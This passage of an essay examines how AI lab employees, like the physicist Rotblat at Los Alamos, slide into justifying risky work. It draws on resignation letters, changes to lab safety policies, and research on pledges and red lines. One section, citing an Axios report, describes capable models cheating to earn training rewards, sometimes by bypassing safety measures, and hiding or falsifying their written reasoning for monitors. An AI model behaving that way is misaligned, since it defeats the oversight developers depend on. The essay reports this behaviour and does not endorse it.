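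These mechanisms can also act on people who oppose the labs. A campaigner whose friends share the cause might sign a petition, then speak at a protest, and a year later urge every lab employee to resign. The foot-in-the-door technique works particularly well for recruiting people like him. Reaching a view by small steps is a reason to check it again, whichever side someone is on, but it does not make the view false.

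## What the slide looks like from inside: Los Alamos and the AI labs

People who spend years building a weapon or an AI model often realize only in retrospect that their reasons for doing the work have changed. A few have described this change publicly. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the atomic bomb project in 1944, gave an unusually detailed account, and former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have recently given their own.

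### Rotblat and the German bomb

Rotblat was a Pole working in Britain when the Second World War began. He did not want anyone to use an atomic bomb, yet he helped to build one. His *Leaving the bomb project* (1985) explains how that happened: "Gradually I worked out a rationale" (reprinted in Miller's *Leaving the Manhatten Project*, 2005). He convinced himself that Hitler would use an atomic bomb unless the Allies could threaten to retaliate with their own. In his scenario, nobody would ever drop the Allied bomb, even on Germany.

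By March 1944 Rotblat was at Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico, living with James Chadwick, who led the British scientists there. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, often came to dinner. One evening Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account*, the part of his essay published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, that he could not vouch for the exact words but was sure of the meaning. He felt that this betrayed an ally whose people were dying in their thousands every day. The physicist Niels Bohr came to Rotblat's room in the mornings to hear the BBC news and sometimes stayed to talk about the arms race he expected between East and West.

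Rotblat worked on for another nine months. The biography *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as saying that he could see from the beginning that his original reason did not really justify his being there. But he could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut, so he carried on, very unhappily. He had started by fearing that Germany would build a bomb, and now he was waiting for proof that it would not. Such proof was much harder to get than grounds for fear, and waiting for it kept him at Los Alamos until late 1944, when he learned that the Germans had given up. Rotblat later wrote in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001) that they had practically abandoned the project as early as 1942. That was before he arrived at Los Alamos, though he could hardly have known it, and a Nazi bomb would have been terrible enough to justify acting on a small chance.

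Many of his colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and Rotblat wondered why they did not leave when he did. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. These colleagues wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the first test. Others believed the bomb could save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to wait until peace to help make sure nobody used it again. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that taking a stand alone would hurt their careers. Rotblat thought these three groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide what to do with it.

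The argument about Japan gave scientists a new reason to do the same work when the old reason no longer applied, though it may have been sincere, and some of those who made it may have been right. The scientists who chose to wait for the test would also have less influence by then, because the bomb would already exist. Rotblat later attributed much of the project's undiminished pace to inertia. In June 1945, before the test, some scientists at the project's Chicago branch sent the Secretary of War a report urging the government not to use the bomb on civilians, but the government did so anyway.

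When Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of spying for the Soviets. Rotblat could easily refute it because it gave dates for invented conversations, but the chief still insisted that he tell nobody why he was going. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds, according to Holdren's *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*.

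Forty years later, Rotblat wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation, because people seem to abandon their morals once a war begins.

### Zarkesh and the most responsible competitor

Rotblat's colleagues found new reasons to continue the same work, whereas Shaya Zarkesh describes Anthropic's work changing while the reason for it stayed the same. Zarkesh researched how to train models to operate computers and later led a team that built internal research tools. In a letter to his former colleagues, published in November 2026, about three months after he quit, he describes three stages in the company's strategy. At first, Anthropic was unsure whether to do capabilities work at all. Then it adopted a policy of staying near the frontier without accelerating it. Over time, this gave way to the belief that pushing toward recursive self-improvement was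 desirable as well as acceptable.

He joined in October 2024, about three years after the company began, so he must have learned about the first stage from other people. He also doesn't say who decided on each change, or when, so the letter is better evidence of how the strategy looked to an employee than of how the leadership arrived at it.

Zarkesh's explanation begins with a belief he shared and still thinks is sincere, that the world would be better off if the people developing very powerful AI understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. Anyone who thinks Anthropic is such a company, and its rivals less so, has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. If a team there proposes two more months of testing before a release, the delay would reduce revenue, as it would at a company that cared only about money, but it might also let a less careful lab take the lead. The delay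 can therefore look like the more dangerous choice. Zarkesh gradually became disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would risk falling behind.

The same reasoning affects how the company sees its competitors. If other labs are careful too, Anthropic has less excuse for speeding up. Zarkesh worries that this gives the company an incentive to think badly of them, especially OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He thinks individual employees are tempted to do the same. People who see themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm, and thinking better of a rival makes that possibility harder to dismiss.

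The argument for staying ahead may be correct if the rivals really are worse and the leader really can influence the rest, and Zarkesh himself says that a competitive position has real value. But the people judging how bad the rivals are also need them to be worse. Any lab can also make the argument, and several can make it about one another at the same time.

Zarkesh says his own doubts grew as he saw Anthropic's competitors come to share many of its concerns. Some evidence outside his letter supports his view of the competitors. Fortune reported in September that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called racing toward recursive self-improvement risky and favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. In November OpenAI published figures on how well its base models predict text, a closely guarded measure of progress, and proposed using them to pace development. Zarkesh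 calls this an olive branch. An essay on pacing by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the disclosure one sentence in more than 4,000 words, according to 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026). Such brief treatment is weak evidence of contempt. As Zarkesh acknowledges, OpenAI may prefer this measure because it suits OpenAI, and it is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do.

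The most useful part of the letter for someone still at a lab is his admission that he did not appreciate the extent of his motivated reasoning until he left, even though he was already questioning Anthropic's effect on the world. He writes that this was partly because he worked among intelligent, well-intentioned people who had the same biases. He had noticed the groupthink while he worked there and described the company's culture as a hive mind, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), but he did not then see that its distrust of other labs might be turning potential partners into enemies.

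Other former employees describe similar reasoning. Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left. In the New York Magazine interviews that 不懂经 summarises, he says that OpenAI emphasised the enormous benefits of AI and so played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic emphasised the danger and needed its competitors to be villains. Both concluded that they should build more powerful models. Daniel Kokotajlo, who did governance research at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, compares the reasoning to a moral debt. The company takes risks now to gain power and credibility and promises to repay the world later by using them well, but it can put off repayment as long as a rival keeps advancing.

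These accounts support Zarkesh's, but the three men are not fully independent witnesses because they belong to a small community whose members read one another's posts.

Zarkesh says Anthropic hires altruistic people and that Amodei acts out of deep care for the world. He praises the company for setting precedents on safety and transparency, publishing valuable alignment research, working with politicians on regulation and raising awareness of the risks. He also lists recent sacrifices it made without waiting for anyone else. It brought in outside evaluators, delayed its next big pretraining run and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work.

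His overall verdict is still negative. He believes Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier itself, by giving Chinese developers models to learn from, and by pushing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. He also thinks its hostility to competitors and to China made cooperation harder. He doesn't try to measure these effects. Amodei has long countered that a leading developer can start a "race to the top", in which its safety methods spread to other companies. There is evidence for that too, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one.

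Zarkesh does not ask anyone to resign in the letter. He wants his former colleagues to talk to people outside the company, and he thinks Anthropic could do a lot of good if it stopped relying on a low opinion of everyone else.

### Coxon and the next model

Jacob Coxon, a capabilities researcher, joined OpenAI in 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned four months later, aged 27. His story contains no series of small compromises. In 不懂经's summary of the New York Magazine interviews, he recalls that the job at first felt much like other mathematical research. He knew the industry was important, but it seemed possible to leave the philosophy and strategy to other people.

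The technology he was helping to make changed. Shortly before he left, he looked at what the company expected from its next models and realised that he might be afraid of them, or of the generation after. Researchers still had to give the models ideas, point them in the right direction and watch over them. He feared that a model might soon have equally good ideas of its own, so that a person could tell it to do good research and leave it running.

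The deciding moment for Coxon was a conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the coming year. He had assumed that society would treat AI as a serious problem by the time superintelligence was close. As he remembers it, some of those involved no longer expected regulation to arrive in time and had even less hope of international cooperation. So the lab intended to go on without the outside help he had been counting on. In his public post, he called entering this "endgame" a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a company's internal chat (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026).

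Coxon is more like Rotblat here than like Zarkesh. Coxon and Rotblat each accepted the work on a condition he did not control, and left when he learned it had failed. A worker in this position may never lower a standard. The danger grows while the job description stays the same, and someone who checks only their own conduct for small lapses would find none.

He also describes why such a person might not act. Anthropic's staff debated the risks at length and wrote essays disputing one another's views, but they also called themselves ants and would move to duller, lower-status jobs when the mission required it. The debate was so courteous that one person could tell another that his company was about to destroy the world, and both could then politely end the call. Staying at the lab also made people feel less powerless, because watching the next model train felt like taking part in events.

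Coxon's description of the two companies fits Wu's. According to Vesti.az's *«Они действительно боятся того, что создают»*, a Russian-language summary of his post, many people at OpenAI had not yet absorbed the scale of what they were doing, while people at Anthropic understood it better and concluded that they had to continue because someone less careful would otherwise get there first. If he is right, the fading of moral questions that psychologists describe may better explain OpenAI, and belief in a cause may better explain Anthropic. But Coxon spent only four months at Anthropic, and one employee sees a small part of any company this size.

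### Values under pressure

Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter of February 2026 is more personal and much less specific. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he writes that he repeatedly saw "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" in himself, in society and in the organisation, which he says constantly faces pressure "to set aside what matters most".

He names no decision that went wrong, and the rest of the letter is warm. He thanks his colleagues for their kindness and their willingness to make difficult decisions. He says he achieved what he came for, including research on why models flatter their users, defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that the company put into use, and one of the first safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough). He wanted to write, perhaps study poetry, and live in a way that felt wholly honest.

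Sharma applies his criticism about pressure to himself and everyone else as well as to Anthropic, though a reader who already distrusts the company can find an accusation in the phrase. He had written about the problem in more detail in two internal documents, one on strengthening the company's safety mission through transparency and accountability. He says he would like to share them but confidentiality agreements prevent it, so whatever evidence he had is still inside the company.

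David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the drafting of its framework for dangerous capabilities and oversaw the safety reports for twelve major releases. After quitting in the autumn of 2026, he argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should run like nuclear plants, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. According to 不懂经, he thought that releasing a product, finding the faults and then fixing them had helped OpenAI grow, but that the consequences of a failure were becoming too serious for this method. He and his colleagues went from one release to the next with hardly any time to consider a fundamental change. Nobody in this account has to rationalise anything, because a team that is always preparing the next report can go for years without asking whether the reports are enough.

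Fewer accounts of this kind come from Google DeepMind. One is from Dex Hunter-Torricke, who spent 15 years as a communications executive, including for Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, and last worked on DeepMind's public messaging. He quit in late 2025 to campaign for restraints on the industry. "I only told half the story," he told TIME about his career. His regret is weak evidence of how DeepMind's researchers see their work, because a company pays its communications executives to tell the favourable half.

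### Who tells these stories, and when

Nearly everyone quoted so far had already decided to leave. Zarkesh says that few people leave Anthropic, and Rotblat was the only one of the many scientists on his project to leave over moral doubts. Employees who had the same doubts, examined them and decided the work was right don't usually publish letters about it. So the letters can show that such a slide is possible and what it was like for the writer, but not how common it is or what share of those who stay have deceived themselves.

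People who left are also a poor source on why others stay. Rotblat based his list of reasons on conversations with colleagues, some of them long after the war, and he couldn't check whether a man who spoke of saving American lives was really thinking of his career. Interviews with people still at the labs show more varied motives for continuing. Qureshi introduces a writer who has had long off-the-record conversations with frontier lab researchers. Some of the researchers were optimistic, some thought the technology would come whatever anyone did, some feared ending up in a permanent underclass, and some wanted to build a worthy successor to humanity. A researcher who has always held that last ambition hasn't drifted from earlier values, though outsiders may find it alarming.

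Hindsight is a problem too. Rotblat's essay appeared four decades after the events, by which time he had long been one of the world's best-known campaigners against nuclear weapons. In the essay he says that until Groves's remark in March 1944, he had thought the work was meant to prevent a Nazi victory. According to the biography, he could see from the beginning that he had no good reason to be there. These accounts could both be true, since he could have believed in the project's purpose while doubting that it needed him. But he may also have remembered his doubts as starting earlier than they did, as people easily do once they know how events turned out.

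Zarkesh wrote only three months after leaving Anthropic, but in that time he had hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, people who work on AI safety, and journalists. He says his view shifted surprisingly far and he became much more certain. He takes this as a sign that he can now see what he couldn't see at Anthropic, and he may well be right. But he had also joined a new group with its own opinions, and anyone who has given up a job at Anthropic has a motive to believe that leaving was right.

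Finally, people cannot always give their real reasons for leaving. For a time, the official explanation for Rotblat's departure was his wife, so someone who counted moral resignations from Los Alamos in 1945 would have found none. A similar count at an AI lab today could be too low, because some people leave in silence, or too high, because others describe an ordinary career move as a matter of conscience.

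### Disputes among people who have stayed

Reports from people still at the labs avoid part of this problem. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. She reports that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some think the problem is fixable, while others think the companies should stop training new models entirely. Another proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the labs and sell only some uses of them.

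The sources gave technical reasons for their alarm. Developers improve models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward, sometimes by bypassing safety measures. Researchers had also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

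Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that their leaders would choose profit over safety. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility begins in training, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. A few days earlier, just after Anthropic went public, Amodei had made a broader written promise that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident in its systems and would not bend to business or political pressure (Wright, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*).

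Mills's sources are anonymous, some may not work at either company, and unhappy people are more likely to talk to reporters. Her report still casts doubt on the idea that staff slide without noticing, because these people have noticed and are arguing about it at work. It also suggests that noticing is not enough, since both companies were still training more powerful models when the report appeared.

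### What the companies changed in writing

Company policies are dated, so their history is harder to revise in hindsight. The clearest case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards if a model reached a level of ability set in advance, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. In the wording PC Gamer quotes, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if those safeguards are not ready.

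On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0, which dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace how it weakened. The first version allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to cross one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The third removed the implied promise to pause and turned several of the more demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

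Version 3.0 also changed the rules on recursive self-improvement. Previously, if a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is much higher, since a model must be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. When a model reaches it, Anthropic commits to pursuing its own published safety goals, but a full argument that risks are low is only recommended.

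Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the overhaul. First, it could not tell from tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not prove from those results that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone, since the strictest level of security against theft was currently impossible, according to a RAND study. Anthropic said that it could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose. An executive was blunter about competition, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

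Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, disliked the change at first and then warmed to it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would break. They also point out that the change did not lower any existing safeguard. Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. It also publishes a list of safety goals, though it mostly judges its own progress toward them. Williams and Freund still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the retreat without publishing similar reports. They also fault Anthropic for letting people believe that the original promise was firmer than it was.

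The documents confirm what Zarkesh says about the pause and that competition was a large part of the reason. They can't show whether it was a good reason, because a company would point to its rivals whether it had talked itself into racing or had honestly discovered that it could not slow the industry by stopping alone.

Other labs have made comparable changes and given similar explanations. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent of Anthropic's policy, to let it reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It reasoned that such a release would raise the danger to the world anyway and limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could achieve. To make such a reduction, OpenAI must announce it, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. In October 2026 the three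 safety employees whom OpenAI had fired told NPR they feared the company would also retreat from a more recent safety commitment. OpenAI denied this.

In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika justified the change by saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

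Some changes have gone the other way. In late 2026 Anthropic delayed a training run and moved researchers to safety work, and OpenAI added requirements that may slow its releases. The two companies were still competing with each other, and Zarkesh's mechanism should make such steps hardest under competition.

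## Telling a slide from an honest change of mind

Suppose a safety researcher refused in 2024 to help release a model that could find security flaws in software, and in 2026 she approves a far stronger one. Whether her standards slipped or she learned something, she will feel that she has thought it through and grown wiser. Trying harder to be honest with herself probably won't tell her which happened, since even Zarkesh recognised his own motivated reasoning only after he left, so she needs evidence that doesn't depend on how sure she feels.

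### Tests that separate the two

Dates are the easiest evidence to get. If she argued in old emails that such releases were safe, before anyone offered her a job that involved them, the job can't have caused the view. If she first took that view two months after joining the launch team, the job may have caused it. The emails are more reliable than her memory. Convenient timing doesn't prove drift, though, because a lab job also gives her better information.

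She can also ask what she knows now that she did not know when she refused. If her reason is that a rival will release a similar model anyway, she could probably have said the same in 2024. Two years of monitoring that found few attacks would be new information. Zarkesh warns that there will be reasonable arguments against almost any way of slowing AI down, and that Anthropic may struggle to separate them from its competitive interests. An employee has the same difficulty, so even a good argument may not be what changed her mind.

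Someone with nothing to gain can better judge whether the evidence is persuasive. *Principles for the AGI Race* proposes that the largest decisions about AI should, at a minimum, involve people without a conflict of interest. The researcher could apply this to her own decision by describing the evidence to a friend who has no shares in the company and no career in AI. Confidentiality limits what she can say, but the same essay suggests asking about hypothetical situations before they arise. A friend who campaigns against the labs is a poor choice because he has a stake too.

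Then she should try to name a finding that would make her leave. If she can't think of one, her belief that she should stay no longer depends on evidence. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* treats this as the test that matters for a lab, which must be able to notice that its efforts are failing and stop scaling until it understands more. The post argues that every major lab fails this test and that people who join will probably fail it too. The prediction about individuals is too sweeping, since Coxon noticed within four months. But the test is a good one, and someone eager to resign should apply it in reverse by naming a finding that would persuade her to stay.

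The last test is whether her line has moved more than once in the same direction. If she weighs evidence properly, she can't expect to be less worried next year than she is now, because that expectation should already have made her less worried. Her probability estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Relaxing her line four times in a row therefore looks suspicious.

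Repeated changes of mind in the same direction can still be honest. Suppose a worker thinks there is a 20% chance that her lab's safeguards are unsound, and that unsound safeguards would fail visibly in 30% of releases, while sound ones never would. One release without trouble lowers her estimate to about 15%, and four lower it to about 6%. Her estimate falls each time, but she isn't biased, because a single visible failure would raise it to 100%. If a safeguard then fails visibly and she stays at 6%, she has stopped learning from the evidence. NASA's engineers made a similar mistake with the shuttle's seals.

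It helps a lab worker to write down, as numbers, how dangerous she thinks a release is and how much danger she would accept. If her estimate of the danger later falls, she may have learned something, but if she would accept more danger than before, her standard has moved and she needs a separate reason for that.

### Safeguards, in the order a worker needs them

All these tests work better with records made in advance. The most useful record is a list of red lines written before joining, preferably before the offer arrives, when the worker has the least to lose by being strict. Someone who already works at a lab can write the list today and use old messages to reconstruct what she would have written before joining.

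The next step is for a worker to schedule reviews on fixed dates rather than wait until something feels wrong, because that feeling may fade. 80,000 Hours advises lab employees to keep asking whether they could switch jobs and whether their recent decisions have made that harder. Every six months, she could compare her current tasks with the original job description to catch changes in the role, reread her red lines, and write down whether she would accept the job if a lab offered it to her now.

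In *When would you leave Anthropic*, Lovkush recounts suggesting something like this to one of the company's capabilities researchers at a house party. He first proposed that lab staff publish their red lines. The researcher replied that people would copy and paste a standard statement with no consequences. Lovkush then proposed a short public note every six months saying that the person had reflected and decided to stay or leave, and finally a private conversation instead. The researcher worried that this would feel like an inquisition but, by Lovkush's account, came to see that it would be useful. Lovkush admits that his memory of the evening is shaky. He also took the researcher's hesitation as a sign of inner conflict, but one conversation at a party is weak evidence of that. The objection about copied statements is a good one, and a private conversation answers it better than a public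 statement because a friend can ask a follow-up question.

That friend should work outside the company. 80,000 Hours warns against a social life in which everyone's income depends on the lab's success, and suggests that researchers spend some of their working time with an outside safety group. A commenter on *Selling out to AI companies is bad, period*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that almost everyone at a lab may think they influence others more than others influence them, and that they can't all be right. The commenter suggests precautions such as an independent social life, a plan for checking one's own views, and saving most of the salary, but accepts that perhaps nothing works.

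Low living costs matter because a worker who spends her whole salary will find it painful to conclude that she should give it up. She needs to start early, because avoiding an expensive mortgage is much easier than getting out of one. Company shares come last because she can do least about them once she has them, and because they create a sharper conflict. Delaying a model can lower the value of her shares but doesn't change her salary. Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) reports that Anthropic asks job candidates about putting its mission ahead of the future share price, but a candidate can easily give the right answer. Coxon's resignation is much stronger evidence, since he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity* (2026).

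### Carlsmith's precautions, and the shares he accepted

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took many of these precautions in public. In November 2025 he left the funder Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design the character of its model Claude. He wrote beforehand that AI had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, that Anthropic might play an important part in this, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. If he later calls the danger small, readers can compare the two statements and ask what changed.

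Carlsmith also settled that Anthropic would have to approve what he wrote about his work there, but that he could write freely about everything else if he made clear that he spoke for himself. He said that if he couldn't do roughly the public writing he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He planned to stay in touch with people who held a range of views, and to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable if he left or the company's shares lost value. He would not promise to resist every argument his new colleagues made, because he had no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions. That is reasonable, since a person who rules out being persuaded can't learn anything. But it leaves him relying on his later judgement, which the other precautions are meant to protect.

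One commenter asked why Carlsmith was taking shares at all, arguing that someone who helps assess whether a model is safe should, as a basic precaution, not stand to lose a fortune if it isn't. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing the shares would do much to remove it. He accepted them anyway, at least for the time being. He wanted to be able to donate, but acknowledged that he also cared about security, freedom, his family and perhaps having children. He planned to keep thinking about it and to give the shares up later if he decided he should.

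An Anthropic employee in the discussion said that the shares hardly affected their decisions. They could not recall ever thinking about the shares when arguing inside the company for things that would cost it money. Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed, but thought that friends, status and the pleasure of being in the know were much stronger sources of bias. Someone else answered that this was a reason to guard against both financial and social bias.

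The commenters who objected have the better argument, at least for people who judge safety. Carlsmith's plan postpones the decision about his shares until he has them, when giving them up will cost more and he will have had longer to get used to the idea of keeping them. A firm date for deciding, or a promise to sell as soon as the rules allow, would have been stronger. Promising the shares to charity helps less than it seems to, because the donor still wants them to be worth as much as possible. The one good argument on the other side is that a colleague who stands to lose the same money may be more persuasive when she asks the company to slow down.

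### Whether promises and reminders work

The best-known evidence that moral reminders reduce cheating comes from a 2008 study by Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely. They asked students to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books from high school, then paid them for the number puzzles they said they had solved. Among students who could cheat, those who had recalled the commandments claimed about one and a half fewer puzzles. *Can Priming Legal Consequences and the Concept of Honesty Decrease Cheating* repeats a stronger version of the finding, in which nobody who tried to recall the commandments cheated.

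A 2018 replication by Bruno Verschuere and colleagues did not reproduce the result. Twenty-five laboratories followed one protocol fixed in advance, and the main analysis covered 4,674 people at 19 of them. Among those given the chance to cheat, people who had recalled the commandments claimed to have solved 0.11 more puzzles on average than the others, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

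Other reminders have had mixed results. *A Call to Honesty* (Aveyard, 2014) found that unscrambling religious sentences did not make Muslim participants in the Middle East more honest on a maths test. In a second experiment, 68% of those who heard the call to prayer were honest, against 53% of those who did not. *Replicating and extending the effects of auditory religious cues on dishonest behavior* (Nichols, Lang and colleagues, 2020) notes that few researchers have tried to replicate work on religious reminders. A Japanese replication, *Stage 2 Registered Report*, tested whether "Don't be a cheater" works better than "Don't cheat". The wording of the reminder made some difference overall, but the comparison between those two phrases was inconclusive. The researchers suspected that some participants ignored "Don't cheat" because it was so familiar. Lab staff could likewise come to ignore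 a mission statement they see every day.

Explicit promises do better. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, a team led by Janis Zickfeld tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States before an online game in which they could evade tax for real money. Ten of the oaths raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no clear effect, and neither experts nor laypeople could predict which would work best. Some professions, including Dutch bankers, already use oaths, according to IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025). But players in the experiment took the oath just before the game, whereas a red line has to work years after someone writes it.

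Quitting smoking is a closer parallel, because smokers have to keep a promise for months despite temptation. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% signed up, but the whole group offered the account was 3 percentage points more likely to pass than a comparison group, and the difference lasted to a surprise test at twelve months. The contract had a clear criterion, someone else checked it, and smokers lost money if they broke it. A worker's private list of red lines has none of these features unless she adds them, and she would lose money by keeping her promise.

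The form of a plan may matter too. In 2006 Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 94 tests of plans that name a situation and a response ("if X happens, I will do Y"). They found that people with such plans reached their goals considerably more often than people with good intentions alone. But people still wanted most of those goals when the time came to act. A lab employee may no longer want to leave when her line is crossed, so a plan will probably help her less than this research suggests.

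### Wording that decides the matter

An Anthropic employee has published some of the commitments they wrote before joining or as each issue came up. They would quit if they concluded that the company was bad for the world on balance, or if they lost trust in its leaders' integrity. They would also quit if Anthropic severely or wilfully violated its Responsible Scaling Policy, misled the public about it, or abolished its Long-Term Benefit Trust (which can appoint most of the board) without a good replacement. They would not count pay or pledged donations as reasons to stay.

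This is more than most people write down, and the replies show how hard such lines are to word. After Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, one critic asked what would count as a violation if that did not. A company that can amend its policy by the proper procedure never has to violate it, and a line about policy violations then adds nothing to the general one about being bad for the world. The line about the trust is much easier to check, but another critic thought the trust already had little practical power. The employee disagreed, citing the trust's right to appoint directors and its review of safety reports. If the critic is right, though, the trust could become useless without anyone abolishing it.

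A pledge can also fail because the person who made it can't see whether it has been broken. In 2018 Demis Hassabis, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and thousands of others promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful government purpose. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), the contract's wording that the system "should not" be used for such weapons without appropriate human oversight is not binding, and Google has no veto. A signatory could justify staying by pointing out that nobody has shown that Google's model is in a weapon, but the work is classified, so perhaps nobody outside the military ever will. Turner thinks signatories have three honest options: explain in public how staying fits the pledge, say that they no longer hold it and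 why, or quit. He quit, and Dean left months later to start a company, though Turner notes that no public information links Dean's departure to the contract. Had the signatories pledged to resign if the company signed a military contract without an enforceable ban on such weapons, they could have seen whether that condition was met.

Imagine a researcher who writes three red lines before she joins a lab.

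| Vague wording | Checkable wording |
|---|---|
| I will leave if the lab stops taking safety tests seriously. | I will resign within 60 days if the lab releases a flagship model before outside evaluators finish every test that its policy required on the day I joined. |
| I will not work on dangerous capabilities. | I will refuse any project whose stated goal is to train models to do AI research. |
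| I will leave if the leaders turn out to be dishonest. | I will resign if the lab publishes a test result that I know is false and does not correct it within 30 days of my report. |

Two years later, the lab is about to launch a new model. Outside evaluators have finished the biology tests and half of the cybersecurity tests. They will do the rest after the launch, so the first line looks half crossed.

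Under the vague wording she stays, because the lab has more testers than ever, the evaluators have found nothing alarming so far, and they need only three more weeks. All of this is true, and a lab that took testing seriously might well behave this way. But the launch crosses the line under the checkable wording, because it requires every test and only half are done. It also matters that this wording refers to the policy on the day she joined. The lab has since changed the policy so that it only recommends outside tests, and under the new version it has broken no rule. A friend could confirm all this from the published safety report without seeing anything confidential. The 60 days give her time to object inside the company and see whether it changes course.

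### The case against rigid lines

Now suppose the evaluators missed the deadline because their own servers failed. The unfinished test repeats one the model has already passed, and the evaluators have told the lab in writing that they see no reason to wait. Her red line still requires her to resign. The lab would lose a careful researcher over something harmless, and her replacement might have no red lines.

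Hassabis makes a general version of this objection in a passage that Turner quotes from a book about DeepMind, arguing that it isn't realistic to fix bright lines years in advance because "you'll probably draw the lines in the wrong places". He has a point, because AI changes fast and a test that seemed decisive two years ago may now mean little. Holden Karnofsky, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, has also declined to name a level of ability at which an AI company should stop. He said that in uncertain cases he would ask what a pause could achieve, including whether governments or other companies would respond. Turner replies to Hassabis that a principle is something a person commits to in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. By that definition, weighing benefits against harms each time is not a principle.

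A detailed list can also make a worker too comfortable. None of the three lines in the table covers Coxon's fear of the next models, for example. A researcher who checks only her list could keep working despite a danger she never thought to include.

Turner's point is strongest when the person doing the weighing has a lot to lose, as most lab employees do. So a worker should keep fixed lines but limit how much a badly drawn one can harm her. She could add what the commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum calls yellow lines, which lead to serious reconsideration instead of resignation. She could also let herself rewrite a red line at any scheduled review, but never after she can see an event coming that might cross it. For cases like the failed servers, she could agree beforehand to have her friend outside the company read the original line and her reasons for writing it. She would stay only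 if the friend thinks the event did none of the harm she had in mind, and resign if the friend is unsure.

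## How much of the harm is one worker responsible for?

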